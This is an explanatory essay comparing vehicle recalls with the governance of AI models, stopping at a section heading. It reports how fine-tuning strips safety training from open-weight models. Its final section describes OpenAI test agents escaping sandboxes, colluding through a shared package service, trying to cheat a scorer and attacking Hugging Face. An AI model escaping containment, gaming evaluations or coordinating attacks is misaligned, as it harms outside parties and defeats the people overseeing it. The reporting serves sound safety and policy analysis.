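Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that could explode with too much force and spray metal fragments at the people in the car. By November 2014, Honda and Toyota had each repaired fewer than 6% of the cars they had recalled over the inflators, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). Carmakers had limited some recalls to certain regions, and when NHTSA demanded national ones, Takata warned that this could lead to deaths by worsening a shortage of replacement parts.

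| Date | Inflators to replace | Replaced | US deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 69 million (expected total) | 12.5 million (18%) | 11 |
| December 2018 | 50 million | 33.3 million (67%) | 15 |
| January 2021 | 67 million | 50 million (75%) | 18 |

The rows come from Claims Journal (2016), Shepardson's *Automakers boost Takata air bag recall completion rates* (2018), and NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). The last row slightly overstates repairs, because its 50 million includes inflators that carmakers had "otherwise accounted for" without repairing them. Even by that count, about 17 million were still outstanding more than six years after the first complaints about slow repairs. NHTSA had ordered carmakers to fix nearly 20 million by the end of 2017, and SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Regulators Slam Low Takata Air Bag Recall Rate by Carmakers* (2018) reports that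 they missed more than 7 million of those.

The recall went much better where carmakers and NHTSA focused on the most dangerous cars. Ford told owners of certain 2006 Ranger trucks not to drive them, and the repair rate rose from 6% to 82% in ten months of 2018. NHTSA reported that year that the repair rate for the riskiest Hondas, from the 2001 to 2003 model years, had reached 96%. The agency also ran a publicity campaign in the eight highest-risk areas.

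### Why nobody can recall published weights

All of this depended on carmakers knowing which cars had which inflators, and on registration records showing who owned them. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no equivalent records. Anyone can copy the file, pass it on and run it on a private machine, so download counts do not show how many copies exist or who holds them.

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. AISI's paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" if the model has dangerous abilities.

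Even if every copy of a model were registered, a recall would still depend on users' cooperation. The owner of a car with a Takata inflator had every reason to want the inflator replaced, but someone using a model to break into hospital computers does not want it repaired and will ignore the notice.

Something like a partial recall is possible. Many businesses use open-weight models through a cloud company, which can replace the version it offers, and a website that distributes weights can delete the file. But these measures mostly affect users who were not going to misuse the model anyway.

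Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also change it. Someone who strips out the safeguards can publish the altered version for others to use without repeating the work, whereas a driver who disconnected a seat-belt interlock in 1974 affected only one car.

### Safety training added at the end

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and picks up most of its knowledge. In post-training, which is much shorter, it learns how to behave, including which requests to refuse. It makes sense to add a safeguard to a finished model through post-training, because repeating pretraining would cost far more.

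Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, which researchers call fine-tuning, and this removes most post-training safeguards with little effort. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make safeguards resist such tampering and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, each a small adjustment of the weights, could consistently undo them. The usual explanation is that post-training teaches the model not to use some of its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place.

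Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards by accident. Companies often fine-tune a model on their own documents, and O'Brien and colleagues found that training on harmless, unrelated text quickly disabled one of the best post-training safeguards.

Tests of recent models suggest that this is a practical problem as well as a laboratory one. In 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of two leading Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and their safeguards barely interfered. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested a third, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that it helped with offensive hacking tasks without refusing.

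### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tried to prevent the model from learning dangerous material at all. Before pretraining, they removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list of specialist vocabulary and set aside any document with at least two of them, about 8% of the total. In the second, a small AI model trained on examples labelled by experts read those documents and returned the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded everything the first had set aside. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

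They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used filtered text for some and unfiltered text for one, so any difference between the two kinds should come from the filter.

The researchers avoided handling dangerous information by measuring proxy knowledge, meaning harmless facts that someone with dangerous knowledge would also tend to know. The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge was poor, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among four options should score 25%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model could not compare the options.

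On the harder version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored much lower than the unfiltered model, though post-training safeguards reduced scores slightly more. The filtered models showed no loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology.

The filter's main advantage was that the knowledge it kept out was hard to put back. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

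O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good material to train on. The proxy test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

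Filtering also failed in several ways:

- A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied along with the question, for example from a web search. A post-training safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences held against an attacker who combined supplied information with fine-tuning. The researchers note that a person who can find the information by searching may not gain much from the model.
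- Filtering seems to work on knowledge and not on behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data, and their models did not reliably become harder to misuse. Being abusive takes no specialist knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove.
- Adding false biology to the training data did not help. In some cases it even raised the models' scores on the proxy test.

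The models were also small, not trained as chatbots, and weaker than other open models of their size. The result is still the best evidence that a safeguard can withstand, at least for a while, attempts to remove it by someone who has the model's weights. The method does not protect models that are already public, and a developer that wants to use it in its next model has to decide before training starts.

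### What later work adds

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested the method on models that learn from protein sequences rather than text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not at others, and the effect was stronger in the larger models. This is encouraging, because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would be useless for the most advanced models. But leading open-weight models are far larger than 3 billion parameters.

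The same paper calls the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem. It describes strict data filtering as the most tamper-resistant method so far, one that takes orders of magnitude more computing to undo than post-training safeguards. It cites O'Brien and colleagues as well as Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which filters individual tokens rather than whole documents. *DETER* (2026) instead suppresses unwanted abilities during pretraining.

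It is unclear how well this carries over to hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. Some knowledge about attacking computers fits that description, but a model that is very good at finding errors in software already has much of the skill needed to exploit them. Removing that ability would probably make the model a worse programmer, which is a much greater loss than forgetting some virology. The evidence of growing ability in open models is also strongest for hacking.

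### How long a rule has

Developers of closed models keep the weights private. The further open-weight models trail the best closed ones, the more time a government has before a dangerous ability becomes impossible to withdraw.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from January to late May, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to have the strictly higher score. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models were not catching up on this measure.

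Epoch thinks the true delay may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed labs also sometimes hold back their best models.

AISI's July estimate covers only hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer networks to test on. For most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3.

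Four to seven months is very little time for a legislature. Even California's quick chatbot law took about 14 months. Suppose a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, and a legislature starts work that day and moves just as fast. When its rule takes effect, an open-weight model with the same ability will already have been public for 7 to 10 months. A legislature that regulates AI as cars were regulated would start even later, because it would wait for harm.

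A rule adopted after a model is released could still govern the next release. Car standards likewise applied to new cars, and the old ones eventually wore out. A model's weights, however, will keep whatever ability they had even after newer models surpass them. Only better defences in the rest of the world can make that ability less dangerous.

AISI therefore describes the delay as preparation time. Organisations with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a comparable open one. This is also a kind of retrofit, but to everyone's software instead of the model. It is difficult, partly because publishing a repair shows attackers where the weakness was. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 per release.

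### The case for open release

People who favour open weights generally accept that publication is permanent and see this as one of the benefits. A business that builds on an open-weight model knows that the developer cannot change it or take it away, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and that no update can quietly remove a safety check. The business can also run the model on its own machines, so private data stays on them.

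Open weights also make models less opaque, since outside researchers can examine the model itself rather than only its answers. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers, for example, used an open-weight model from Meta to draw up their list of terms, then published their own models so that others could study them. AISI also uses open-weight models for some of its own safety research.

The economic argument for open-weight models is that competition lowers prices. Any company with servers can offer such a model to customers, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model also got less far. Attackers pay the lower price too. In December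 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, included lower costs among its reasons when it urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

Open models can also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can protect against millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk, thinks this is overstated. He points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

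Both can be right, because defenders differ. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack. A small hospital has to wait for a supplier to build that defence into a product, and the supplier could probably have used a closed model. Hugging Face's experience is a good argument for giving capable defenders wide access, but weaker evidence that everyone needs to be able to download the weights.

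### How much risk open models add

The hardest dispute is about what an open-weight model gives attackers that they did not already have. They can search the web, try to trick a hosted model into helping, or use an older open model. If those work nearly as well, holding back a new model adds little protection and denies everyone its benefits.

Uren (2026) argued on the legal website Lawfare in June that open-weight models had advanced enough to make the debate over restricting Mythos, Anthropic's strongest hacking model at the time, irrelevant. Tests by CAISI and AISI do not support his timing. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI found it level with closed models from before Mythos. Since the gap is a few months, Uren's claim is more premature than wrong, unless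 open-weight developers prove unable to repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos made. AISI says its results cannot predict whether they will.

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This shows that attackers find open models useful, but not that the attacks would have failed without them.

However, comparing each release only with what is already public can miss the combined effect of several small gains. On Epoch's index, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142 and Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026. Several open models came out in between, and none raised the record by more than about four points. A regulator could reasonably have judged that each one added little, yet together they added more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A sensible test would also cover the likely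 effects of several more such releases and whether defences are improving as fast as the models.

### Decisions before release

If a developer cannot recall a model, the important decisions come before publication. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists staged release among the measures that need more research. A developer could, for instance, offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American laboratories publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, they would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

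Some Chinese companies are already more cautious. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of recent models before releasing them, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

Pressure from the Chinese government may explain part of this, though Z.ai acted before the government proposed export controls on advanced AI in October. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft could restrict overseas access to the most capable weights while leaving many hosted services alone. That distinction is sensible if the worry is that nobody can recall released weights. The proposal also matters more than an equivalent American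 one would, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could implement a complete ban on open weights at all.

The draft's thresholds include 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models of early 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, a seventeenth of the compute threshold. A rule based on training compute alone would not have covered it.

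## Driverless cars and driver assistance under road safety law

A company that runs driverless taxis keeps control of its software, which a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, owns its cars and can change the software in all of them within days. It also has a regulator, NHTSA, whose power over defects covers driving software as well as brakes and airbags. The agency has therefore spent several years overseeing repairs to AI already on the road.

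Driver assistance software steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot, the best-known example, combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. A driverless car needs nobody at the wheel. Smith (2026), a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* that the company behind such a car is its driver, acting through its software and its remote staff.

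Driver assistance has largely repeated the history of the car. Carmakers sold it to millions of people, some of them died using it, and a large recall followed years later. Driverless cars have come under closer control while they are still rare, partly because states such as California require a permit to run them.

### Crash reports without mileage

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered carmakers, software developers and fleet operators to report crashes in which an automated system was running at the time or within the 30 seconds before. They originally had one day to report a serious crash. Since a 2025 amendment they have had five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Driverless operators must also send monthly reports of lesser crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage.

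On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and on 28 January filed the report that the order requires, according to NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation.

The order does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports. A company with 100 crashes in 100 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 10 crashes in a million miles, but the reports would show ten times as many crashes for it. The reports also omit crashes that companies never hear about and traffic violations that don't cause a crash, such as running a red light without hitting anything.

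The order collects evidence about cars already in use but doesn't require them to pass a test before they go on the road. American self-certification doesn't provide such a test either, because no federal standard measures how well software drives. The European Union requires approval before sale, and since 2022 it has had a procedure for approving fully automated driving systems, in which officials examine the maker's safety evidence. According to Smith, new cars in the EU must also meet many safety requirements that don't apply to new cars in the United States. For driverless taxis, state permits partly make up for the lack of federal approval, but they do little about driver assistance in private cars.

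### Tesla's recall of two million cars

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, writes that she asked the US Senate to regulate AI in vehicles in 2016, weeks before Joshua Brown died in a Tesla running on Autopilot. Tesla recalled Autopilot more than seven years later. By then NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen.

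The recall of December 2023 covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla with Autopilot in the United States. Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the fix. Tesla made the warnings larger on some models and checked drivers' attention more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and as they approached traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a simpler way to switch the system on, so that drivers would be less likely to think it was steering when it was not.

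The Takata repairs went on for years, but Tesla sent this fix over the internet. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 90% of the cars had it by the first quarterly report in 2024, and 99% by the end of 2025.

It was much less clear that the fix worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes an inquiry into the recall that the agency opened in April 2024, after learning of 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Its engineers had covered the camera that watches the driver and could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The simpler way of switching Autopilot on was optional, and on cars already sold it was off until the owner turned it on in a menu. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had sent out other updates, meant to reduce skidding and some high-speed crashes in turning lanes, without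 making them part of the recall.

Those 20 crashes alone do not show that the recall failed. If owners drove hundreds of millions of miles on Autopilot in those months, 20 crashes might be an improvement. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on and off, and with and without the fix.

Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on transport technology for more than 50 years, thinks Tesla could easily have done more. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, he points out that Ford and General Motors use infrared cameras to check where the driver is looking. Tesla could also have limited Autopilot to the type of road it was designed for, though owners might have disliked that as much as drivers disliked the seat-belt interlock in 1974. A software recall is quick and cheap, but the company chooses the remedy and has little reason to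 remove something its customers paid for.

The courts have also put pressure on Tesla. In 2019 a driver using its driver assistance ran a stop sign and hit two people, killing one. According to Smith, Tesla said for years that it did not have key crash data, and acknowledged having it only after an independent expert recovered it from the car. A jury's verdict included $200 million in punitive damages. The victims could sue only because they were not bound by Tesla's customer contracts, which would have sent the dispute to private arbitration.

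### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise quickly showed regulators and some journalists a video of the first collision, but did not show them the dragging or mention it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permit that month, without having to wait for a federal defect investigation, which can take years, or for more people to be hurt. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors has since closed its robotaxi business.

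Shladover writes that an internal review found serious problems with Cruise's safety culture. Unlike its main competitors, Cruise had no chief safety officer. A crash report would not have revealed that, but people looked into it because Cruise had withheld information. Regulators could act because it is illegal to operate without a permit or to lie to federal investigators. The case also shows how much the system depends on companies telling the truth, since only Cruise had a complete record of the crash.

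Companies do not automatically learn from one another. Smith assumed that after this crash every operator would make sure its cars could detect something underneath them. Waymo cars later killed a cat and a dog in circumstances that made him doubt that every operator had done so.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars were designed to do this, but also to avoid blocking buses. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove past the flashing lights.

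NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around the front of a school bus while children were getting off. Nobody had been hit, so the incident was outside the crash-reporting order. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that earlier incidents were likely.

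Waymo fixed the fault quickly. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. Waymo owned every car, so it had no other owners to notify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said it knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the software fix, since some cars did not have it until 17 November.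 But two more incidents followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the NTSB, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, began its own investigation. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) put the district's count at 24 that month.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's recall had worked, as it had done for Tesla's. It said most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo completed the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

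As with ChatGPT's sycophantic update, a company changed one thing, made the product worse at another, and sent out a repair within weeks. OpenAI could go back to an earlier model that it knew reasonably well, but Waymo wrote a new fix and needed several more months of real school runs to learn how well it worked. The school district helped by keeping its own count.

Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026. One was for cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded road, and the other involved construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted its cars' use of freeways while it looked for the cause of the construction-zone problem, whereas a carmaker that has sold its cars can only ask owners to stay off a road. Waymo's cars began using freeways again on 25 June.

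### When the whole fleet has the same problem

A power cut disabled traffic lights in part of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars sent requests for help at the dark junctions faster than remote staff could handle them, and stationary cars added to the gridlock. Waymo had planned for individual lights failing but had not considered many failing at once. Smith says a federal advisory committee had described this danger a year earlier. He credits Waymo with publicly explaining what went wrong, but points out that the power cut affected only one part of one city, where only about two thousand driverless cars were running. An earthquake could be far worse, particularly once a city depends on driverless cars.

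*San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that further traffic jams followed on 4 July 2026 and that the city took its complaints to Washington. The jams are a mild example of the scale premise. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, so a city rarely faces thousands of mistakes at once, but cars that share software can all stop for the same reason. If the stopped cars blocked a fire engine, crash statistics would miss most of the harm.

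### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crash rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number it would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance in those areas. It counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

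| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected from humans | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | About 1,025 | About 185 |
| Airbag inflated | 82% | 357 | About 435 | About 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | About 58 | About 3 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two numbers in each row. For serious crashes, 55 is 95% of about 58, and subtracting 55 from 58 leaves three.

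The human crash rates are based on police crash records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo raises the human injury rate because people do not report every minor injury to the police. An edition with data to December 2025 used human crash rates on surface streets (ordinary roads, not freeways). Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so a company could look safer than it is by comparing its freeway driving with human driving in town.

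Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check much of it. Waymo must report its crashes to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order, and the company shares its data and methods. The journal Traffic Injury Prevention accepted an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, in which Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

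The average human driver is also easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving a car with bad brakes. A careful driver in a new car would come closer to Waymo's record. Waymo can also choose its cities and suspend service in bad conditions. But the gap is too large for these factors to explain all of it, and the average is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing ordinary drivers with Waymo. Waymo had only three serious crashes, but even nine would have been an 84% reduction.

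Deaths are harder to compare because fatal crashes are rare. Shladover calculates that Americans have one fatal crash for every 3.6 million hours of driving, or 411 years of nonstop driving. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about 3.3 deaths in 271 million miles. If deaths occur independently, a fleet as deadly as the average driver would have a 4% chance of driving that far with no deaths and a 16% chance of doing so with at most one. A single crash could therefore change the conclusion. *Driving to safety* (2016), quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, found that a comparison based on deaths and injuries could take from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

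These figures cover only Waymo, so they can't be used to judge other driverless cars, or Teslas in which the driver is supposed to pay attention.

### Results first or proof first

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer, think the United States was too cautious about driverless cars. In R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, they blame opponents who warned in 2017 that the public would become crash test dummies. Congress failed to pass two bills that would have helped driverless cars spread. More than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024. Thierer and Frazier conclude that "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance", and they want the same approach to AI in general.

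They accept that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths. If driverless cars had done 1% of all American driving in those years and cut deaths per mile by 80%, they would have saved roughly 2,200 people (278,000 × 0.01 × 0.8). That is many lives, but less than 1% of the total. The estimate also assumes that the cars would have been as safe as Waymo's are now. Nobody had evidence for that in 2017, so the expected benefits were as speculative as the feared harms.

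Cummings, who went on to advise NHTSA on safety, drew nearly the opposite lesson in 2023. She argued that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it is harder to find. She also warned that a system needs constant maintenance as the world changes. One Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had predicted the bus's position as if it were an ordinary bus. She wants regulators to limit where and how such systems operate and to issue permits accordingly, but she opposes a ban or a pause.

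Waymo's record has weakened her first point, because its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, despite any errors its programmers make. Her point about maintenance has held up well, and the school bus fault is a good example.

Smith notes that a company needs millions of miles on public roads to show directly that its cars are safe, but a regulator has to decide before then. He thinks the best available guide is whether the company deserves trust, which it earns by explaining why it believes its cars are reasonably safe and by publishing its failures along with its successes. He wants companies to keep a written safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, and to update it for as long as the cars are in use. Shladover would also have regulators approve the safety case before the cars go into service.

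Trustworthiness is hard to define in a statute, and an honest company can still be wrong about a repair, as Waymo may have been. But Thierer and Frazier need much of what Smith is asking for, because results can guide policy only if someone publishes them in full, including the mileage. Waymo has made the best case for driverless cars by publishing its results this way. The crash reports alone are not enough to make an equally good case for or against Autopilot.

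### Congress in 2026

The 2017 bills failed, and the United States still has no national law specifically for driverless cars. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 on 10 February. FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) listed no further action in June.

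Driverless trucks have had more success. On 22 May the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for a $580 billion highway bill that includes the first federal framework for them (Holland & Knight, 2026). Large trucking companies welcomed it, while an advocate for smaller operators had concerns (Marquette, 2026, *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking*). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

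The dispute over the car bill is mostly about the states' power to regulate. Companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Smith replies that the states are the ones that can order an unsafe vehicle off the road, as California did with Cruise. He found a dozen ambiguities in the part of the bill that overrides state law, including whether a state could still require something like a driving licence for automated cars. He also thinks the bill could stop states from requiring manual controls that a firefighter could use to move a stalled taxi.

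Much would then depend on NHTSA, which has recently lost staff. Smith describes the cuts to its automated driving team as "particularly devastating" and says the workers in a single McDonald's would easily outnumber those who remain.

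## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing inside its own research network broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Unlike a driverless taxi operating on public roads under a permit, the model that carried out most of the intrusion was not a product in service, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Nobody died and most of the damage was repairable, so the case is a fair test of whether AI companies learn from accidents less serious than a disaster.

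### The hacking test

OpenAI wanted to measure how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other was an internal research model of similar scale, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent tries to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden answer, known as a flag. OpenAI switched off several safeguards that its customers' versions have, so it could see the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

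Some of the tasks may have been impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). All the sandboxes got software packages from one shared service. Agents worked out how to leave each other messages there, and on 8 July they used a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

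Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that there were roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active.

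Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already obtained their flags by a shortcut. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag that they had not earned properly. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. Either way, the agents were trying to cheat, but the attack could not have raised any agent's score because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a flag had been obtained.

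Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One stopped for that reason, then resumed after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few refused and left the board. But of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, more than 90% joined in.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the incident before it reached anyone else. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

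| Date (2026) | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed around this time, but the evaluations went on |
| 27 June | A security alert flagged agents scanning the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked out the package service | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, tightened access and resumed testing on 7 July |
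| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the test and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The responders on 27 June already knew that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the incident leaders did not understand what that meant. The repairs in early July cleared the board only as a side effect, and agents built a new one within about a day after testing resumed. In another post that July, OpenAI described an internal model that kept looking for ways around its sandbox where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. This fits the pattern of known but neglected hazards that Kroll and colleagues describe.

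OpenAI also had AI monitors that read the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it had not switched them on for the July tests. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote very openly about their plans. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight.

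### How Hugging Face caught it, and the damage

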